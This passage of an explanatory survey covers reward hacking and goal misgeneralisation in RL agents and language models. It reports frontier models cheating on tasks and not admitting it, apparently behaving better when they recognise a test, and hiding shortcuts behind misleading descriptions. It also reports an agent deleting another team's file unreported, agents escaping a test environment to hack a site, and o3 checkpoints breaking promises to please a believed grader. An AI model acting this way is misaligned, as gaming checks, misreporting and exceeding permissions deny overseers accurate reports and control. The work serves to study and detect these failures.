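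### How often current models cheat

The models in that study are now old, and rates have changed a great deal. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In December, the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were reported to cheat far less than their rivals.

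The primary source for the December news is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models doing ordinary tasks. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines one rate from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same results.

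| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst.

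These results are consistent with the British ones, because every model can cheat at least once even if the best model rarely cheats. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs, independently each time, has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 125 runs. An average rate also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would have a rate of 0.8%.

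The rate also depends on what counts as cheating. Gray Swan includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This resembles carelessness as much as gaming a score.

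Some evidence also suggests that low rates partly reflect models recognising tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

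On a larger set of tasks that peralice was still developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave the two models the same rate. Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, which hid what the code did. Because the descriptions seemed honest, the cheating at first looked like a grader error. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had known grading flaws but no trap set by the researcher.

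The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, obvious tests may understate how often models cheat in ordinary use. The newest models from the two leading developers probably cheat less than most others, given how large the differences are, but nobody yet knows how much less outside a test.

Even rare cheating can have serious consequences. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

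### How to check an agent

The cases suggest four checks that a designer can prepare before training starts. The easiest is to record a measure of task performance that isn't part of the reward. For CoastRunners, this could be the share of the course completed. For a coding model, it could be a set of hidden tests, plus a faulty test like Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' that no correct program can pass. The measure has to stay out of training, because an agent rewarded for it may learn to exploit it too.

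When an agent fails more often and earns less reward, it is usually just playing badly, but a rise in both failures and reward suggests an exploit. Saunders and colleagues tracked deaths and reward in Road Runner while a second network tried to block the agent's fatal moves. Early in training, the death rate jumped several times and the reward fell each time, because the agent was playing badly. After 16 million frames, deaths and reward rose together. The agent had learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, a way of dying that the second network failed to recognise.

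A separate measure catches only the failures that its designer thought of, so someone also has to watch whole episodes, not just highlights or average scores. If an exploit appears in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of missing it in n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The Q*bert bug worked in 8 of 30 games, so a person who watched five would have had about a 21% chance of missing it. If an exploit appears in 0.8% of episodes, a person would have to watch about 370 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. It is more efficient to start with the highest-scoring episodes, where the Q*bert bug would have been obvious, and then add some random ones to catch exploits that raise the score only a little.

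Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tried to automate part of this work by comparing an agent's choices with those of a trusted agent. None of their detectors worked well in every setting. An agent may also differ from the trusted one because it plays better, so a person still has to check what the detector flags.

Varying the conditions helps to show what the behaviour depends on. A short random delay at the start made the Q*bert exploit fail in most games, which suggests that it relied on precise timing. A designer could also change the suspected cause, for example by stopping the targets in the CoastRunners lagoon from reappearing. If the agent then leaves the lagoon or its score collapses, the reappearing targets were the reason it stayed.

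Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used pairs of conditions in this way to test language models. In one setting, the model acts as a customer service agent and is told to send every customer a link for rating its work. A single missing link proves little, since a model can omit a link by mistake, so the researchers compared how often it left out the link for friendly and angry customers. If it omitted the link for 5% of friendly customers and 30% of angry ones, they would count the difference, 25 percentage points, as gaming. The same approach can test whether a model behaves differently when the prompt mentions a benchmark.

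The last check is to work out what the best policy under the written reward would do. In a small grid, a computer can find it exactly, as Jueng did. No one can do this for a whole Atari game, but a designer can still compare particular strategies by hand. A loop that earns c points every k steps has a return of

c × γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ)

Suppose a loop earns 10 points every 50 steps, and finishing the game earns 100 points after 300 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the loop has a return of 15.3 and finishing has a return of 4.9. Raising γ to 0.999 changes these to 195 and 74, so the loop still has the higher return. Giving later rewards more weight doesn't help here, because the loop never ends. The designer would have to limit the loop or make finishing worth more.

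If the agent has already been trained, the quickest version of this check is to have a person play the game as intended and calculate their return using the training reward, including any clipping and discounting. If the person's return is higher than the agent's, the agent has not found the best policy and needs better training or exploration. The reward may still be flawed, since there may be an even better exploit that the agent has not found. If the agent is not doing the task but its return is higher than a skilled person's, the reward is more likely to be the problem.

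## Testing what the agent has learned to pursue

An agent can earn all its reward by doing the task as intended and still have learned to pursue something else. Two policies that act alike in every situation that arises during training earn the same reward, so training does not favor either one, but they may act very differently in new situations.

### Two cues that always coincide

Suppose an agent faces a left-hand door and a right-hand door, one of which has a coin on it. Opening the door with the coin earns 1 point, and opening the other earns nothing. The designer wants the agent to find the coin, so the reward is correct. But in every training level the coin happens to be on the right-hand door, so an agent that always opens the right-hand door earns the same reward as one that always opens the door with the coin.

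The agent estimates the value of each door from two cues:

value = w₁ × coin + w₂ × position

The coin cue is 1 for a door with the coin and 0 otherwise. The position cue is 2 for the right-hand door and 0 for the left-hand one, on the assumption that position is easier to see than the coin. Both weights start at 0. After opening a door, the agent changes each weight by 0.1 times the error in its estimate times that weight's cue.

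The first time the agent opens the right-hand door, it estimates a reward of 0 and receives 1. The error is 1, so w₁ rises to 0.1 and w₂ to 0.2, and the estimate becomes 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The error halves with each further success, and the weights settle at 0.2 and 0.4, where the estimate is 1 and learning stops.

If the coin moves to the left-hand door, the agent estimates that door's value at 0.2 and the empty door's at 0.8, so it opens the empty door. More training on the old levels would not help, because the agent's estimates there are already perfect. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit those levels equally well. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the agent would always find the coin, but it learned to rely on position because position was the stronger cue.

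A few levels that separate the coin from its usual position can correct this. Suppose the coin is on the left in one level out of 50. The agent opens the right-hand door, expects a reward of 0.8 and gets 0, so the position weight w₂ falls from 0.4 to 0.24. The ordinary levels that follow raise both weights until the agent predicts their reward correctly again, with w₁ at 0.264 and w₂ at 0.368. Each unusual level shifts some weight from position to the coin. After six of them, about 300 levels in total, the coin counts for more than position, and the agent opens whichever door has the coin.

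Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little of the reward it was trained on in new conditions because it still acts capably but towards a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in trained agents. If an agent can no longer act competently in new conditions, the failure is one of capability instead. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward.

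The failure occurs only when training is varied enough to teach real skill and some other objective matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. Langosco and colleagues point out that almost every realistic task meets both conditions. They expect an agent to learn a substitute that it recognises more easily, or achieves more often, than the intended objective.

### Ignoring the coin in CoinRun

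The two-door example is a simplified version of CoinRun, a running and jumping game in which a program generates every level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents perform on levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and dies if it touches an obstacle. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, which is at the far right in every level, no matter how many levels the agent practises on.

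Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind and tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Training on varied levels had taught them skills that carried over to new levels, but it hadn't taught them to pursue the coin.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

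Success rates in this test are easy to misread, because an agent running to the end often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The study suggests that even this small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents got the coin slightly more often than that, so it may have had a weak influence on them.

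The agents might have learned to run right, or they might have learned to run to the wall that always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so its policy was to run right. But the critic, the part of this actor-critic agent that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Saying that the agent's goal is to run right therefore describes only the agent's policy.

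Three more experiments separated other pairs of cues.

| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| A yellow line as the target | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Twice as many chests as keys, with reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

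It is hard to say that the agent in the yellow line experiment made a mistake. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so a designer who cared about lines had never expressed that preference in a form the agent could learn from. A substitute goal need not match the intended one perfectly, as the experiment with keys shows. A key is useful only for opening a chest, but while keys were scarce, collecting them was a good way to earn reward. In the test, fetching surplus keys only delayed the last chest and so lowered the discounted return.

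Variety in training was less effective in the maze than in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over an increasingly large region in the corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. There is no known rule for how much variety is enough.

Calling any of this a "goal" could be reading too much into the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues check this by comparing two explanations of a recorded run, either that the policy is pursuing some goal or that it is an arbitrary rule linking situations to actions. When they moved the target in a small grid, one policy went to the target's old location. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was pursuing a goal. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in environments much larger than such a grid.

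### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

Atari games contain coinciding cues too, although no experimenter put them there. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height closely matches the ball's. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) confirmed an earlier finding that agents learn to steer by the opponent's paddle instead of by the ball.

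They showed this by changing values in the console's memory so that the opponent stood still after returning the ball. The ball still behaved normally, so the game should have been no harder. In Pong, the final score runs from −21 to 21. The average score of agents trained with PPO fell from 16.0 to −12.6, while random play scored −20.1. Agents trained against the modified opponent from the start reached 18.1, so the same kind of network can learn to play this version well. In the ordinary game, it had not needed to watch the ball.

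Delfosse and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation, but it fits the definition less neatly than CoinRun does. The CoinRun agent visibly carries on towards the wrong place, while the Pong agent just misses the ball. One could describe the Pong agent either as competently lining up with the wrong paddle or as trying to return the ball with a bad method. Either way, its score of 16 points in the ordinary game did not reveal the problem to the designer.

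Looking inside the network did not reveal the problem either. Researchers often do this with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence the network's output. In Pong, these maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect if the agent understood the game.

### Making games easier for people and harder for agents

A drop in score on a changed game proves little if the change made the game harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrated on changes that should make games easier or keep them equally difficult, and also tested people. They tested agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games. The standard agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, with the emulator repeating the previous action a quarter of the time. The agents then played each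 variation 30 times without further training.

To compare the agents with people, Blüml and colleagues chose 15 games and one variation of each. They report 128 participants, recruited online, in their main account, but 134 and 160 in other passages. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played its variation for 15. The researchers did not select participants for skill at games.

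The table shows scores before and after the change for seven of these games. IMPALA is an actor-critic agent from DeepMind that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
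| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

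To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play from every result, then calculated the percentage change between versions. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO fell from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a loss of 85%. People rose from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, a gain of 55%.

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that chased the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. Most agents lost most of their advantage over random play in most of the games.

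IMPALA held up best among the agents that learn from raw pixels. Its average across the variations stayed above the benchmark set by professional game testers, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of IMPALA's training that might explain its robustness, but they did not test them. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen instead of pixels and choose actions with decision trees. Changes of colour hardly affect agents of this kind, but most changes to how a game plays still caused them trouble.

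The comparison with people is uneven. Participants always played the changed version last, after up to half an hour of practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights were frozen. As few as eight people played each game, so the human averages are very uncertain. The agents also often remained the better players. IMPALA beat the human average by a wide margin on the changed versions of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The results strongly support the claim that agents depend on details that people disregard, but they don't justify the paper's title, which ranks the two by intelligence.

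The drops also have more than one cause. An agent that can no longer play Breakout when the ball turns red has lost track of the ball, which is a failure of capability rather than the pursuit of a different goal. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo should climb to her captive joey, but she also earns points by punching monkeys, and agents prioritized the punching. Removing the monkeys removed their main source of points, so the scoring is part of the problem. Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the version without enemies from the start, and those agents scored 0 too. A person can see that the goal is to reach the joey, but an agent has nothing to learn from until it reaches the joey by chance.

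### The displayed score in Amidar

Atari games show the score on screen, and it rises whenever the agent earns reward, so an agent could come to depend on the digits. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, noticed signs of this in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character.

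They considered that the agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or that it might have been using the score to track its place in a route. Amidar is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always have the same results, so an agent that repeats a successful route sees the same scores at the same places and could have memorised which move goes with each score.

Atrey and colleagues used a rebuilt version of the game whose internal state they could edit, and altered the displayed score in four ways:

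- they reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- they replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- they fixed it at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game
- they started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step

The agent clearly depended on the digits. All four changes made its reward differ from normal over the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. Atrey and colleagues single out two changes that made play worse, the resets and the random numbers, both of which destroyed the order of the scores.

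Yet the saliency maps hardly changed. The score was about as prominent in them when the agent was playing normally as when the altered digits caused it to die. Across the four changes, the correlation between the loss of reward and the change in the score's prominence ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. A map shows how strongly some pixels affect the output at one moment, and the score's pixels would matter under both explanations. To tell the explanations apart, one needs to know what the agent does with the digits. The four alterations showed that the digits affected play, but they didn't settle how the agent used them, because scrambled digits would confuse both an agent watching for a rise in the score and one using the score to look up its next move.

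Researchers had nevertheless been drawing such conclusions from saliency maps alone. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that relied on these maps, and only three came with a further experiment. One popular claim was that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The maps did highlight the tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks to move the tunnel to the other side, the highlight did not move with it.

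### Whether agents come to want reward

The Amidar agent could see the score, but agents don't normally observe the reward itself. The learning algorithm uses the reward to change the network's weights, and the network chooses actions from the screen alone. So it is unclear what it would mean for such an agent to want reward, although people often talk as if every reinforcement learning agent wants it.

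Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this way of talking is usually wrong. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot gets a reward for putting away trash, training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognising trash, heading towards it and putting it away. The robot may end up seeking trash without ever representing reward. Turner concludes that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal intrinsically and above all else. Turner also concludes that a reward function isn't a statement of how good each outcome is, so nobody can infer a trained agent's values from it.

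The two doors illustrate the mechanism. Reward changed the agent's weights for the coin and for position, but the agent had no weight for reward itself because reward was not among the cues. CoinRun is weaker evidence for the argument than it seems. The agent ran right instead of fetching the coin, which suggests that it did not want reward, but an agent that wanted reward and wrongly expected to find it at the end of the level would have done the same.

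DQN poses a more general problem for the argument because it always takes the action with the highest predicted return, and in that sense it is designed to pursue reward. Turner's point still applies to how the network makes those predictions. It predicts return from whatever features of the screen were correlated with reward in training, and it will keep pursuing those features after they no longer lead to reward.

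The argument also allows for an agent that learns to pursue reward itself. If reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, it could strengthen computations about reward. The agent would first need some concept of being graded, and would have to act on it often enough in training for reward to strengthen the habit. An Atari agent has no such concept, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about how developers train and grade them, which makes them much better subjects for the test.

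### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This is hard to measure because, as with the two doors, two cues coincide. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that follows the developers.

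To separate the cues, Højmark and colleagues had to change what a model believed about its grader. Stating a new belief in the prompt does not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one run, a model identified the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. The researchers therefore used training to instil the belief. They described an imaginary world in which the grader had a certain preference, and had a language model expand the description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. They then trained the model under study to predict these documents. The documents covered only what the grader and others preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

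A belief about the grader alone would still be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. Each set of documents therefore gave the grader and a rival authority opposite preferences, and a second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and the rival opposes it) − (rate when the rival favours it and the grader opposes it)

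A model that cares about neither has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the rival has a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that developed its abilities without safety training. In the main test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish a coding task. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

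| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the late checkpoint did what it believed the grader would reward. It usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so this apparently good behaviour depended on that belief. In one run from the first condition, it wrote in its reasoning that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then that the grader would run unit tests, and then planned the deception. Højmark and colleagues describe their printed examples as cherry-picked, so this run may not be typical.

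The late checkpoint already broke the promise about as often before any of this training, so the 87% does not mean that the documents taught the model to lie. The other set of documents did change its behavior, cutting the rate to 9%. At the early checkpoint, both sets lowered the rate, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap between the two sets early in training and a large one late.

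The researchers had developed the method on choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law on these choices, across 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew during o3's training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed less. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

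Two further checks support the measure. Højmark and colleagues trained models to each please a particular authority, and the method usually identified which one, though it often failed for the model trained to please users. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that rewarded tampering with unit tests. On short programming tasks, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

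The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The trend over training comes from a single run of one model, which is now old, and the checkpoints had none of the safety training that a released model gets. The tasks were mostly short pieces of programming. Training on millions of words of invented documents may change more than the intended belief. But both copies got the same treatment, so a side effect could produce the gap only if it favoured the grader. A model may also fail to recall the new belief during a complicated task, so a small gap doesn't prove that it isn't reward-seeking. The researchers compared only a few authorities, and another, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have outweighed the grader.

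Newer models show some of the same signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they pushed the model's activity away from this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

### What each side can still maintain

The results are compatible with Turner's account of what reward does. If thinking about the grader led to higher marks during o3's training, reward would have strengthened that thinking, just as it strengthened running right in CoinRun. The early checkpoint's small gap also fits this account, since it suggests that the tendency grew with training. The study does not show that any model values reward for its own sake. Its definition deliberately covers both a model that wants approval as an end and one that seeks approval to protect some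 other aim, for example by avoiding further modification. A habit of doing whatever is likely to be checked would produce the same gap.

Someone who expects agents to become reward-seekers can reply that a model which breaks a promise because it believes the grader wants it to is already doing what they feared, whatever its underlying motive. Turner's claim that agents will not value reward "intrinsically and primarily" may still be true, but it is little help in predicting what the late checkpoint would do, whereas the checkpoint's beliefs about the grader predicted this very well. Whether a model wants approval for its own sake becomes important when the grader is absent or powerless, neither of which Højmark and colleagues tested. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would then have nothing definite to pursue, while one that had sought approval to protect another aim could start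 acting on that aim.

Both sides have reason to worry about how to remove the tendency. In CoinRun, a designer can move the coin away from the end of a few levels, and the agent learns to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level. No training task can separate the grader's approval from the reward, because the grader's mark is the reward. A model that correctly works out what the grader rewards will get full marks on every training task, however varied the tasks are.

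## Correcting, supplementing or replacing the score

When the reward is flawed, the smallest repair is to change a single rule. Larger repairs limit what the agent may do, treat the written reward as uncertain, or discard the score and learn a reward from people's judgements.

### Patching the reward or the game

A patch changes the reward or the game so that one exploit no longer raises the score. Two examples are the boundary change that kept StarCraft's built-in player from fighting for the agents and the check for the key trick in Montezuma's Revenge.

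Patches are easy to make, but after the best exploit is removed, the agent can switch to the next best. Suppose finishing a boat race earns 3,000 points, while three different loops earn 3,600, 3,400 and 3,100. If the designer removes the targets from the best loop, a well-trained agent moves to the one worth 3,400, and it finishes the race only after the third patch. The designer can't count the remaining loops in advance, because the agent shows only the best one it has found. Adding 700 points for finishing would make it worth more than any of the three loops, and the agent would then finish the race as long as no undiscovered loop is worth more than 3,700.

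A patch can also be too weak. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) hid the end of each Seaquest game from the agent and added a small penalty there instead. The submarine has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to do so, because staying down gave it more time to shoot enemies, and the extra points outweighed the penalty.

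Wang and colleagues think ad hoc patches to a grader are not enough for language models, because these models can reason about how the grader works and look for any weakness in it.

### Constraints and separate objectives

A constraint leaves the reward alone and limits something else, called the cost. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while its expected cost stays within the limit. The usual method puts a price λ (lambda) on the cost:

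total = reward − λ × cost

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, for 10 points a day and 4 collisions a year, or slowly, for 6 points and 1 collision. The limit is 2 collisions a year. If λ, the penalty subtracted for each collision, is 1, the totals are 6 and 5, so the robot drives fast and breaks the limit. If λ is 2, the totals are 2 and 4, so it always drives slowly, which is safer than the limit requires. An algorithm can adjust λ during training, raising it while collisions are above the limit and lowering it while they are below.

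The best permitted policy is to drive fast on a third of days, which gives exactly 2 collisions and an average of 7.3 points. No fixed penalty makes this policy better than all others, because at λ = 4/3 both speeds and every mixture of them have the same total. This is why a single reward could not express the delivery firm's fuel limit.

Osei penalized the cleaning robot to stop it from hiding dirt under rugs. The robot got 1 penalty point for each patch it covered, plus 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the 40-step episode ended. Each point was multiplied by a fixed weight, λ, and subtracted from the reward. With λ at 2, covering a patch earned 1 from the sensor and lost 2. The robot never received the true measure, the number of patches it delivered to the bin.

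In this small world, the cost measures the gap between sensor and task exactly:

sensor gain = deliveries + cost

Each patch that the sensor stops detecting is in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip, and the robot can hold only one at a time. The robot trained on the sensor alone had a sensor gain of 2, with no deliveries and a cost of 2. The robot trained with the penalty had a gain of 3, with two deliveries and a cost of 1. A hard cap on the cost would therefore guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given sensor gain, though Osei has not tested one.

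That remaining cost of 1 conflicts with Osei's statement that the final policy abandoned no dirt. The robot covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode holding a piece of dirt. Discounting may explain this, because picking up dirt earns 1 at once, while with γ at 0.95 a penalty of 2 that arrives 30 steps later counts for only 0.43. Picking up dirt and never delivering it therefore raises the discounted return when at least 14 steps remain.

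The study used one fixed map, and its cost function covered only the two tricks available there. In a more complex environment, it would not penalize a third trick. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the more general point that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still exploit a wrong reward.

Designers can also keep the objectives separate, as Vamplew and colleagues recommended, and combine them only when the agent chooses an action. For example, a robot could rule out every action with a predicted collision risk above 1% and take the fastest of the rest. But the designers still have to think of including collisions as an objective.

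### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design is meant for situations that nobody thought of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

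The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice's reward gives 10 points for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for each cell of dirt and 3 for each cell of grass. The reward has no term for lava, so crossing lava subtracts nothing. In training, the robot learns to cross six cells of dirt instead of taking a shortcut across four cells of grass.

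We can infer a lot about the penalty for grass from the training route. Suppose the true penalty is either 3 or 1, and Alice could have written either figure. If it is 3, the dirt route is worth 4 and the shortcut −2. With β at 1, Alice would then write the grass-avoiding reward with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁻²), or 99.8%. If the true penalty is 1, the shortcut is worth 6 and the probability is e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁶), or 12%. If the two penalties seemed equally likely at first, the fact that Alice wrote the grass-avoiding reward raises the chance that the true penalty is 3 to 89%.

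The same calculation gives no information about lava. There was no lava in training, so Alice's opinion of it didn't affect how likely she was to write the reward she wrote. If the robot started out thinking a cell of lava was equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, it still does. Suppose the robot must choose between a short route, over two cells of dirt and three of lava, and a long one, over nine cells of dirt.

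| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −22 | 8 | 38 | 8 | −22 |
| Long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally gives lava a middle value and drives through it. A robot that maximises the average reward also drives through it, because the lava's possible harm and possible benefit cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route whose worst-case reward is highest.

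In simulated grids where lava covered 5% of the test map, these robots entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In another test, two sensors agreed throughout training but later disagreed about some cells, much like the coin and its position in CoinRun. The robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. The method also worked when the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and had no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the written reward used those labels. The labels are not a simple weighted sum of the measurements, which made the inference harder.

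The main drawback, shown in the +10 column, is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as firmly as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer instead. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and it has to solve a planning problem many times, which limited the experiments to small grids. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments, and combines those rewards into one.

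### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour they could not describe in a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this ability to train agents that never received the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and chose the better one. A network called a reward model learned to predict their choices, and its output served as the agent's reward while people continued to make new comparisons.

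If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Totals of 2 and 1 give the first clip a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses the second clip, which had a 27% chance, training raises its total and lowers the other in proportion to the error of 0.73. Chess rating systems likewise use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

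Comparisons of equally long clips depend only on the difference between the clips' total rewards, so they cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. Such a constant can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. Christiano and colleagues hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent because those signals give away information about the task. This made play one continuous run, which happened to avoid the problem.

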